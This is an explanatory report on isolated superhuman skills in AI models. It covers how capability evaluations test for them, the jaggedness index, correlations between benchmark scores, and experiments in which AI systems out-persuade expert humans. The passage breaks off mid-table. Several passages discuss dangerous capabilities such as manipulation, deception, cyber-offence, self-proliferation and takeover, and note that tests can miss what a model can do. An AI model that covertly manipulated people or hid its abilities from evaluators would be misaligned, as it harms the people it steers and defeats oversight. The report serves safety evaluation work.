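# Isolated superhuman skills in AI models and what capability evaluations miss

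## What an isolated dangerous skill is and how models are tested for danger

An isolated skill is one at which an AI model is far better than its general ability would lead us to expect. General ability is the common factor that makes a model that is good at one test likely to be good at others. For example, a model that writes sound computer code usually does well at mathematics too. Chess programs are a familiar and harmless example of an isolated skill, since they beat every human player and can do nothing else. An isolated skill becomes a safety concern when it could do serious harm, as with breaking into computer systems, designing a pathogen or changing what large numbers of people believe.

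Developers and government institutes look for dangerous skills with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. An evaluation suite is the set of these tests that an organisation runs on a model before making a decision about it. Most suites cover a short list of threats, and most of the effort goes into testing the largest general models. A model that is exceptional at one harmful thing but ordinary at nearly everything else might therefore go unnoticed.

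The best-known statement of this worry is a social media post from October 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, which had 3.7 million views, and Lee (2023) reported it for Fox News as a warning in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. Altman predicted the order in which abilities would arrive but gave no date, and he did not say whom the AI would out-persuade or in what setting. The notes to an October 2025 interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), record that he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about an AI deliberately taking over.

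### Earlier forms of the idea

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on what he called cognitive superpowers. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* lists the six: intelligence amplification (an AI improving AI systems, including itself), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. On this account, AI agents might have very different skill profiles, and a narrow skill could produce others. For example, a system good at AI research could build itself the social skills it lacks. However, Bostrom was unsure that a machine could hold one superpower for long without the rest. He thought creating any of them was probably "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a machine with general human-level intelligence.

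Kaj Sotala gave the narrow case more weight in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018). Sotala pointed out that superintelligence matters to the argument only because it is assumed to include the abilities needed for a takeover. A system with only those abilities would be just as worrying, and people watching for superintelligence might miss what Sotala called a "dumb" AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that roughly matches people across cognitive tasks). Sotala named social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as "crucial capabilities". In the book chapter behind the post, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala wrote that these could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence.

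Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, applied this idea to persuasion and denied that persuasion is AGI-complete. Most of the tools Kokotajlo described already existed in weak form: software that tests political messages, feeds that select the news, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader during a conversation. A chatbot that can't hold a good conversation might still make a good coach. Kokotajlo and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to, because Bostrom's superpowers must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, while Kokotajlo's argument requires only tools that improve faster than people's defences. Even then, Kokotajlo expected the progress to be gradual and the damage to public reasoning to be modest.

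Beth Barnes's 2021 work on risks from AI persuasion, cited in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), gives a technical reason to expect the skill early. A persuasive conversation lasts minutes or hours, its effect on the listener can be measured soon afterwards, and there are skilled humans to imitate. Training a model in long-range strategic planning has none of these advantages. Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute training conversations between an AI and people paid $20 an hour.

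Barnes also gave arguments against this worry. Evolution should have made people hard to manipulate by strangers they have no reason to trust, political canvassing in the United States seems to have very small effects, and what people say right after a conversation may not reflect what they believe or do later. Barnes put the chance that highly competent persuasion would become feasible at least a year before long-range planning at 15%, but described the number as made up. "Highly competent" meant that, about half the time, a person who had been warned that the AI might lie would still end up trusting it more than other sources for some days. The estimate was 30% for a milder form of persuasion, an AI companion with about as much influence as a charismatic partner.

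By 2022 the idea had entered formal definitions of risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) counts a system as having "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans on *some* set of tasks that bring power, and names persuasion and manipulation among them. The system need not excel at everything. A year later Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, turned the concern into a programme of testing. The authors, who came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, listed nine dangerous capabilities:

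- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it)
- self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running)

They offered the list as incomplete, and expected the most dangerous scenarios to combine several of the nine.

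### A peak in a general model, and a model built for one thing

The term "isolated skill" covers two situations that call for different tests.

In one case, a developer trains a large general model that turns out to have an unexpected peak in one skill. Shevlane and colleagues treat this as a normal hazard of current methods, which can produce skills in deception, cyber offence or weapons design that the developer did not aim for. The peak would show up in the model's capability profile, which is its scores on many skills, each compared with a human reference group. Most scores might be at the level of a competent graduate while one was beyond any specialist's. The developer will probably test such a model because it is large and new, but the tests may not include the skill in question.

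In the other, somebody trains a small or weak model for a single purpose, producing a specialised model with little ability outside its domain. The usual method is post-training, which follows a model's training on its main body of text. A developer might collect thousands of conversations, record which replies changed people's minds, and train a reward model on them to predict how well a reply will do. The reward model can then pick the best of several candidate replies, or reinforce good ones during further training. The developer expects the resulting skill, but it surprises everyone else because evaluators have little reason to examine a weak model. Shevlane and colleagues aimed their proposals at "frontier" models, which they loosely defined as models that are near or above the average level of the most capable existing ones and also differ from others in scale, design or mix of abilities.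 A small persuasion model could have a very strange mix of abilities and still not be capable enough to meet the first condition.

"Isolated" and "superhuman" are separate properties. A small model that persuades as well as a good salesperson has an isolated skill that is not superhuman, while a model that beats the best humans at every task has superhuman skills that are not isolated.

### From a threat to a decision

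A capability evaluation starts with a description of a threat and ends with a decision about a model. Shevlane and colleagues describe an early test for manipulation that shows the steps, a game at Google DeepMind called "Make-me-say". A language model must get a human partner to say a word chosen in advance, and the partner doesn't know that this is the aim. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

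Evaluators begin with threat modelling, which means describing how harm would come about. In this case, a model talks to many people and steers them, without their noticing, into doing things they would not otherwise do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as influence through communication, including rational argument and emotional appeals, and manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour without that person's full awareness or understanding. Several companies' safety frameworks call the corresponding risk harmful manipulation. Make-me-say counts as manipulation because the partner does not know what the model is trying to do.

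**Choosing a substitute task.** Evaluators cannot ethically test whether a model can talk a person into a crime by letting it succeed, so they need a harmless task that draws on the same ability, such as getting someone to say "umbrella". Success at this task may not carry over to the real threat, since a person who gives up a word easily may still refuse to reveal a bank password. A model could also win without any subtlety by asking what people carry when it rains. According to Bengio and colleagues, one of the main weaknesses of current testing is that many benchmarks (standardised tests for comparing models) do not accurately measure the ability they are meant to measure. The designers of a word game would have to add rules, perhaps voiding a round if the partner guesses the purpose.

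**Bringing out the ability.** A model's first attempt may be far below its best, so evaluators use prompting, tools and extra training to bring out its full ability, a process called elicitation. For Make-me-say, they might describe successful strategies in the instructions, let the model plan in private before each reply, or train it further on transcripts of games it won. Developers also train models to decline manipulative requests, and a model that declines to play scores zero. That zero reflects the model's tendencies and doesn't show what it could do if someone removed that training. Evaluators can miss a great deal of a model's ability. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance.

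Suppose the model gets its partner to say "umbrella" in 55 games out of 100. Some partners would have said the word anyway, so evaluators need a control group whose conversations nobody steers. If the word comes up in 10 of 100 control conversations, the model's contribution is 45 percentage points. Studies of persuasion use the same subtraction, measuring the persuasive effect as the difference in average agreement, in percentage points, between people exposed to persuasion and a control group.

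The evaluators then need something to compare the result with. They can use a human baseline, which is how well people do at the same game under recorded conditions, or a capability threshold, which is the level of a dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or withhold the model. They can also measure uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model's help than without it. In Make-me-say, human players would get suggestions from the model as they typed, and the evaluators would compare their results with those of players working alone. This test would detect Kokotajlo's coach, which a direct contest between model and human could miss.

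Evaluation results go into a risk assessment, which guides decisions about the model. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to delay or pause a training run if the results were worrying enough, and to use evaluations to help decide whether and how to release a model and how tightly to guard it. Their rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims of its own. This applies even if the model behaves well in ordinary use.

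Decisions about models often depend on what a test could not rule out. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They could do this because biological weapons were on their list of threats and they had run the tests. Companies don't test for a skill that no one has described as a threat, so this process can't lead them to add safeguards against it.

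### Superhuman compared with whom

Whether the invented result of 55 wins in 100 counts as superhuman depends on which people the model is compared with. If paid online workers who play the same role win 30 games, the model is better than they are. If professional negotiators win 50, it is slightly better than the average professional, although a difference of five games in a hundred could easily be luck. If the best single negotiator wins 70, the model is not superhuman.

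Sources differ on which human standard, if any, they use to judge a model's skill. Bostrom's standard is the rest of civilisation combined. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* sets the bar at the best humans. Shevlane and colleagues describe persuasion without a human comparison, so a model has the capability if it is effective at shaping beliefs. Altman used the word "superhuman" without specifying a comparison. In this report, "superhuman" means better than the best humans tested under stated conditions.

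Test conditions need to be stated because they can reverse a result. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". A Make-me-say contest played by text prevents human negotiators from using their voice and facial expressions. A three-minute limit favours whoever types fastest. Partners who know they are talking to a machine may be more guarded, and human players on a flat fee may not try very hard. Success with strangers also shows little about influence over people who have talked to the same system every day for a year.

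A model can also hold thousands of conversations at once, so it could persuade more people than any human ever has while being no better than an average canvasser in each one. That total may be what matters to someone worried about an election, but it depends on cost and scale, so a contest between one model and one person will not measure it.

To check Altman's forecast, then, someone would have to specify which persuaders the AI must beat, what it must change and in whom, how long the change must last, and which medium it must use. They would also need an equally specific test for general intelligence, since Altman predicts that one will come well before the other.

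## Why AI ability is uneven and how unevenness is measured

GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released in September 2026, is nearly perfect at some very hard tasks and poor at some that professionals do every day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. A comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The same table lists it at 29.8% on a simulated robotics test.

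Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and its form has changed quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues illustrated it with simple failures, such as miscounting the objects in an image or not recovering from a basic error during a long task. By November, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that simple errors were no longer the main problem, although AI still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Performance in weak areas can also improve between versions. From version 5.1 to 5.2, Anthropic's Fable model rose from 17.9% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index and from 27.6% to 64.9% on the robotics test.

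Raw percentages are a poor guide to how uneven a model's abilities are, because they depend on how hard each test is. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them unsolved as of August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, so its scores in mathematics alone range from 3% to 97.6%. But no mathematician had solved those two problems, whereas a score of 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index means falling short of a professional about four times in five. To compare a model's skills with one another, an evaluator has to measure each score against what people can do.

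### Where the unevenness comes from

Training data partly explains why AI ability is uneven. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, builds a small language model for the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia invented a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop to mark a solved board. Each sentence lists the starting position and then the tile that moves at every step. The model predicts the next move by predicting the next symbol, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. It learns the puzzle only from the solutions Bhatia supplies, which would not help it with any other task.

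General models learn from far more varied text, but that text has gaps. Programmers publish their code along with corrections and explanations, whereas few people write down how they turned a client's vague brief into a finished video.

Reinforcement learning probably adds to the unevenness. In this form of post-training, a model attempts a problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This is easiest when a computer can check the result, for example by comparing an answer with the known solution or running a program's tests, which it can't do for a logo or a marketing plan. Persuasion is more like mathematics in this respect than it seems, because of the quick feedback that Barnes described.

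Developers also tune models towards particular goals. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's development included "targeted training for professional environments", and the model's gains over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were very uneven. Its score rose from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, but only from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench, a life-science test. This fits the idea that models improve most at the tasks developers train them for, although OpenAI's figures cannot show which training caused which gain.

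In the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and fine-tuning on examples may both make ability more uneven, because they improve a model on specific goals. More or different data in the main training run may have the opposite effect. They offer this as a hypothesis for developers to test. If it is right, unevenness could be growing, since Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from post-training, which includes both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

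### The jaggedness profile and index

Morris and colleagues also proposed a way to measure unevenness. An evaluator picks a list of skills and a group of people to compare the model with, either ordinary adults or experts. For each skill, the evaluator subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. The result is a z-score:

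z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A z-score of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the average person. If human scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of people score higher than that, and about 2% score higher than a z-score of 2.

Some models outdo people by enormous margins, and some tasks are impossible for people, so a few skills could swamp all the others. Morris and colleagues therefore suggest clipping the z-scores at a limit C. With C = 3, any value above 3 counts as 3 and any value below −3 counts as −3. The clipped z-scores, side by side, make up the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is their standard deviation:

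J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here N is the number of skills, zᵢ is the clipped z-score for skill i, and z̄ is the mean clipped z-score. J is 0 for a model with the same clipped z-score on every skill, and it can't exceed C. An evaluator can track unevenness over time by subtracting the older model's J from the newer model's. A positive difference means the newer model is more jagged.

Morris and colleagues give an example using two versions of Google's Gemini and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples.

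| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z | Gemini 3 Pro | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |
| Average z | | | | 0.49 | | 1.38 |
| J | | | | 1.50 | | 0.91 |

With only two skills, J is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, J is half of 3.01, or about 1.50. It is about 0.6 lower for Gemini 3 Pro because that model improved much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics. The low point in the example has since disappeared, as GPT-6 Astra scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a z-score of about 1.50 relative to the same people.

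The index summarizes overall unevenness reasonably well, but it would be poor at detecting an isolated skill. For example, a model with 19 skills at the human average and one, say persuasion, at the limit of 3 has a J of about 0.65. A model with ten skills at +0.65 and ten at −0.65 has the same J, though it is only a little better than people at some things and a little worse at others. J would also be 0.65 if the first model's persuasion score were −3, so the index doesn't distinguish an exceptional strength from an exceptional weakness.

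Testing more skills makes the problem worse. When one skill is at 3 and all the others are at 0, J equals 3√(N − 1)/N, which is 0.65 for 20 skills, 0.42 for 50 and 0.30 for 100. An evaluator who adds skills to the list to catch more dangers therefore makes each danger count for less in the index.

Clipping removes information about very high scores, which are the ones that matter here. A model at z = 3 in persuasion has the same profile and index as a model at z = 12. Often the highest possible score on a test is below the clipping limit. A perfect score is a z-score of only 2.50 on AIME 2025 and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. A model with full marks on both would have a J of 0.47, even though neither result showed any weakness.

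The change in J can mislead too. Morris and colleagues suggest that large changes may be an early sign of safety problems. In their example, J fell, which they read as a smoother profile, but the mathematics score moved further above the human average, from 1.99 to 2.29. If the rising skill had been dangerous, someone who followed only J would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a single number loses detail, and they want people to read the profile alongside it. But the profile depends on which skills are listed. Lists based on theories of human cognition have about ten to twenty broad categories, which are easy to read but may leave out abilities that people don't have. Lists of practical skills can be much longer, and one European catalogue has about 14,000 entries.

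A better way to find an isolated skill is to take the highest score in an unclipped profile and measure how far it exceeds the score predicted from the model's other results. The size of that gap depends on how closely skills rise and fall together.

### How closely skills rise together

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that scores rise and fall in perfect step. Correlations are higher for AI models. The same paper reports an average of 0.73 across 591 models and twelve tests, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. Epoch AI's median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category,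 such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

Factor analysis and principal component analysis are closely related methods for summarising these correlations. Both look for a weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. When one combination accounts for most of the variation, researchers call it the common factor.

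The newest results are in Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which uses a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard. The main analysis covers twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations, which can include the same model at different effort settings. A single component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in scores, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a share of 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%.

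The highest and lowest estimates of how much a single component explains of the variance in models' scores come from the narrowest and broadest collections of tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses data from an index of 39 benchmarks, one component explained about half. Ability may look more general when researchers test fewer kinds of it, though the studies also differ in their models and methods.

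Zhu measured what the common factor leaves out by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting each model's score on it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of paid work and multi-step tool use, a plain average of the other scores predicted 77% of the variance, and three factors predicted 81%. When Zhu used decision trees to make the predictions, which fitted these benchmarks less well, the three factors did worse than the average. The plain average's typical error was about 0.47 standard deviations, so a model's other scores predict a hidden skill fairly well, but the prediction can still be moderately wrong.

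Epoch AI found a second, weaker component in its data, of borderline statistical significance. Models at one end of this component did well at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, and badly at vision and advanced mathematics. Nearly all of them were Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI's explanation is that Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and that this work did not carry over to advanced mathematics.

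Krakauer removed the common factor and found two clusters in what was left. Models that did unexpectedly well at competition mathematics also tended to do so at graduate-level science, and models that did unexpectedly well at school arithmetic tended to do so at writing code. Correlations between the clusters were negative. Krakauer takes this as evidence of specialisation beneath the common factor, but removing the factor produces some of this pattern by itself. Subtracting a nearly equal-weighted average from five scores leaves remainders that add up to about zero, so they correlate at around −0.25 on average even without specialisation, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two positive clusters are better evidence, though they come from only 19 models.

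Studies also disagree about how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one early study found three and another found only one, and such results are hard to reconcile when neither the tests nor the models are varied enough.

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, which raises the correlation between any two tests. Epoch AI notes that this inflates its own figures for benchmarks that cover many years. To tell whether a new model is unusual among its contemporaries, an evaluator needs a correlation with this trend removed. When Krakauer removed it, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Zhu found that the common factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was wide enough that there may have been no fall. Model size has a similar effect. Zhu reports that when Kearns (2026) adjusted for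 it on an older leaderboard in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

The common factor might also be weakening as developers do more post-training. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the factor explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when models trained for long reasoning began to appear. But the later group has only four models, and the common factor is still strong in Zhu's much larger sample from 2026.

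Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers pay for each improvement. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters for isolated skills because, in a contingent world, a developer who paid to improve only one ability would get a model that excels only at that. Epoch AI's example is the Go program AlphaGo, which was as narrow as any chess program. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world.

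### Why the size of the correlation matters

How often an isolated skill should turn up by chance depends heavily on the strength of the common factor. A simple model shows why. Suppose that:

skill = r × general ability + √(1 − r²) × independent noise

General ability and the noise both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so each skill does too. The number r is the correlation between a skill and general ability. Standard deviations here measure differences between AI models, not between people, so a peak need not be superhuman.

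If a model has exactly average general ability and r = 0.6, the chance that at least one of its 50 skills is more than two standard deviations above average is about 27%. The formula multiplies the noise by 0.8, so a skill passes +2 when its noise exceeds 2.5. This happens 0.62% of the time for any one skill, so the chance for at least one of 50 is 1 − 0.9938⁵⁰. At r = 0.9, the formula multiplies the noise by only 0.44, so the noise has to exceed about 4.6, and the chance for 50 skills falls to about 1 in 9,000.

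Someone who thinks r is 0.6 should therefore expect a peak of this size in about one average model out of four, whereas someone who thinks it is 0.9 has little reason to look for one. The published studies fall between these values. In the simple model, two skills correlate with each other at r², so the average correlation between benchmarks gives an estimate of r:

| Source of the estimate | Correlation between benchmarks | Implied r | Chance of at least one peak in 50 skills |
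|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, no adjustment | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1 in 3,100 |
| Krakauer, trend over time removed | 0.71 | 0.84 | 1 in 200 |
| Epoch AI, benchmarks from different categories | 0.68 | 0.82 | 1 in 100 |
| Kearns, effect of model size removed | 0.48 | 0.69 | 1 in 8 |

The highest chance is about 400 times the lowest, although all four estimates describe a strong common factor. Removing a trend also changes what counts as a peak, because two standard deviations among models of the same age or size is a smaller absolute difference than two standard deviations among all models.

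A higher correlation makes peaks lower but doesn't eliminate them. The largest of 50 independent noise values averages about 2.2, so an average model's best skill is roughly +1.8 when r is 0.6 and +1.0 when r is 0.9. Higher peaks are also more likely to appear when there are more models. Among 10,000 models of average ability, we would expect about one to have a skill above +2 even at r = 0.9.

These numbers depend on strong assumptions. At high r, the results depend on the far end of a bell curve, where real scores may not follow that shape. The calculation also uses the same r for every skill, though persuasion may depend less on general ability than coding does. But measurement error in benchmarks lowers the observed correlations, so the true r may be higher than the table implies.

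The assumption of independent noise is also doubtful. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that it is acceptable to assume random, independent errors when people take tests, but not when AI systems do, because their scores shift systematically with the wording of a question, the surrounding context and the model's settings. If related skills share their noise, as Krakauer's clusters suggest, fewer models will have a peak, but those that do will tend to have several.

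Most importantly, the calculation gives only the chance that a peak appears in a general model by accident. A developer who trains a model for one skill is deliberately choosing the noise term for that skill, and correlations among general models provide little evidence about how high it can go.

### Watching the general level instead

There is a good case for paying less attention to peaks in single skills. If one factor explains most of the differences between models, dangerous abilities should mostly rise along with everything else, and the general level would give the earlier and more reliable warning. Morris and colleagues, who make a version of this argument, call the general level a floor from which peaks rise, and they expect a higher floor to make dangerous peaks more likely. They also argue that planning a biological attack or a complicated computer intrusion takes reasoning, coding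 and specialist knowledge together, so a high and even profile may be more worrying than a jagged one. This argument is strong if serious harm usually requires several skills at once.

General ability is also much easier to track than a long list of separate dangers, because developers and independent testers already publish the scores. Tracking it covers even dangers that nobody has listed, provided they follow the common factor. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had both high general ability and a dangerous skill. It nearly completed the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and OpenAI judged that it met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

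A general score can barely change while one skill improves a lot, as happened between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that the score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number, rose only from 60.9 to 61.2. OpenAI also tested whether the models could build working attacks from software vulnerabilities of the previous three months, and the score on that test rose from 5.5% to 39.0%.

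Differences between companies' models can be even larger. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 63.1 on the same general index, slightly above GPT-6 Astra. But on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports 12.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Refusals may explain part of the gap. The gap was much smaller on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into attacks, where Claude Opus 5 scored 70% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

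These comparisons don't refute Morris and colleagues, because a combined index measures the average skill level, not the floor, and both OpenAI models were already highly capable. A rising general level is still a good reason to expect new dangerous skills, but it is much less useful for predicting which skill will jump, or when. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this, warning that people who track only the floor could be surprised by a sudden peak. Specialised models are a harder case because their general level stays low.

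The benchmarks behind the common factor also cover only a selection of skills. Zhu's twelve test academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long texts, following instructions, and paid or multi-step work, but not persuasion. Finding out how closely persuasion follows general ability therefore requires experiments in which AI systems try to change people's minds.

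## Persuasion: AI systems against expert humans

General AI models now change people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers do, at least in text conversations of about 15 minutes. Only a few years ago, AI systems were losing to expert debaters. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence, from four experiments with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), preregistered all four experiments, which means they filed their plans before collecting any data. They released the paper in June 2026 and revised it that November.

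### From losing debates to rough parity

In 2012, IBM began building a debating machine called Project Debater. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) explain how it worked in *An autonomous debating system*. It searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, added general arguments that people had written or edited in advance, and used a template to arrange the material it selected into a speech. To reply, it listed points the opponent might make, checked which of them came up in the opponent's speech, and used the answers it had prepared.

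In February 2019 the machine debated Harish Natarajan, a former European champion, on whether to subsidise preschool. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two four-minute speeches and a two-minute summary. The winner was the side that won over more of the audience. The machine argued for subsidies, which 79% of the audience already supported, so it had few people left to convince. According to Scientific American, the machine faced three experts in public and beat one of them, in 2018, but was slightly inferior to them on average.

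Slonim and colleagues also had online workers rate opening speeches on 78 topics without knowing the source of each speech. Project Debater scored higher than every other automatic system and close to the human experts, but still significantly below them. The researchers concluded that debate, unlike competitive games, lay outside AI's "comfort zone".

Large language models soon became about as persuasive as ordinary people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, and found no detectable difference on average. The studies had 17,422 participants and used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The combined effect was a Hedges' g of 0.02 in the AI's favour. Hedges' g is the difference between the AI and human averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small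 correction for sample size. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.05 to 0.09.

Results varied widely between the studies behind this average. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation was real and the rest was chance. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, which gives an AI no opportunity to answer objections. When the researchers analysed model, format and topic together, single messages did about half a standard deviation worse than conversations. But they estimated six numbers from twelve results, and their analysis ranked GPT-3 models above GPT-4 models, an implausible result that suggests it was partly fitting noise.

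One of the seven studies already showed an AI lead in conversation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. For each question, the persuader tried to steer the quiz taker towards one of two answers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. Quiz takers chose the AI's answer 67.5% of the time and the human's 59.9% of the time. The AI's lead was larger when persuaders argued for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). However, the AI became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while the humans did not. The human persuaders were also ordinary online workers rather than experts.

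Debating systems also improved. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes DeepDebater, in which teams of language-model agents retrieve evidence, draft arguments and criticise one another's work. Expert debate coaches preferred its cases to human-written ones. But it won its rounds in simulations judged by another AI, and pleasing a debate judge is different from changing a listener's mind. Until 2026, nobody had tested whether language models could out-persuade highly skilled people in conversation.

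### The contest with experts

In three of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in political attitudes. Each participant first answered three questions about a UK policy, and the answers were averaged into a rating from 0 to 100. The ten policies included keeping the monarchy, admitting more immigrants and raising the state pension age, and the wording of each mentioned a drawback. A website then randomly assigned the participant to an AI or a human persuader, without revealing which. The two exchanged written messages for up to ten turns, typically over 14 minutes, and then the participant rated the policy again.

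A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. The researchers estimated the persuasive effect relative to this group with a statistical model of this form:

final rating = starting rating + issue + group + earlier conversations + persuader + persuadee

The model estimates a weight for each term from the data, and the weight on "group" gives the persuasive effect. The last two terms account for some persuaders being better than others and some persuadees being easier to persuade. Without them, the model would treat 20 conversations by one debater as coming from 20 different debaters.

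The AI persuaders were OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20, though not every experiment used all six. The researchers told the models to focus on providing information, which earlier research had found was the most effective way to change attitudes.

The random laypeople who faced the AI were online workers who broadly represented the UK population. To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 online workers held 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies by voting for the ones they expected to argue best. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had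 typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Pay and bonuses | Preparation | Persuasive effect, in points (95% interval) | AI's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice; 3 hours' practice | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
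| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
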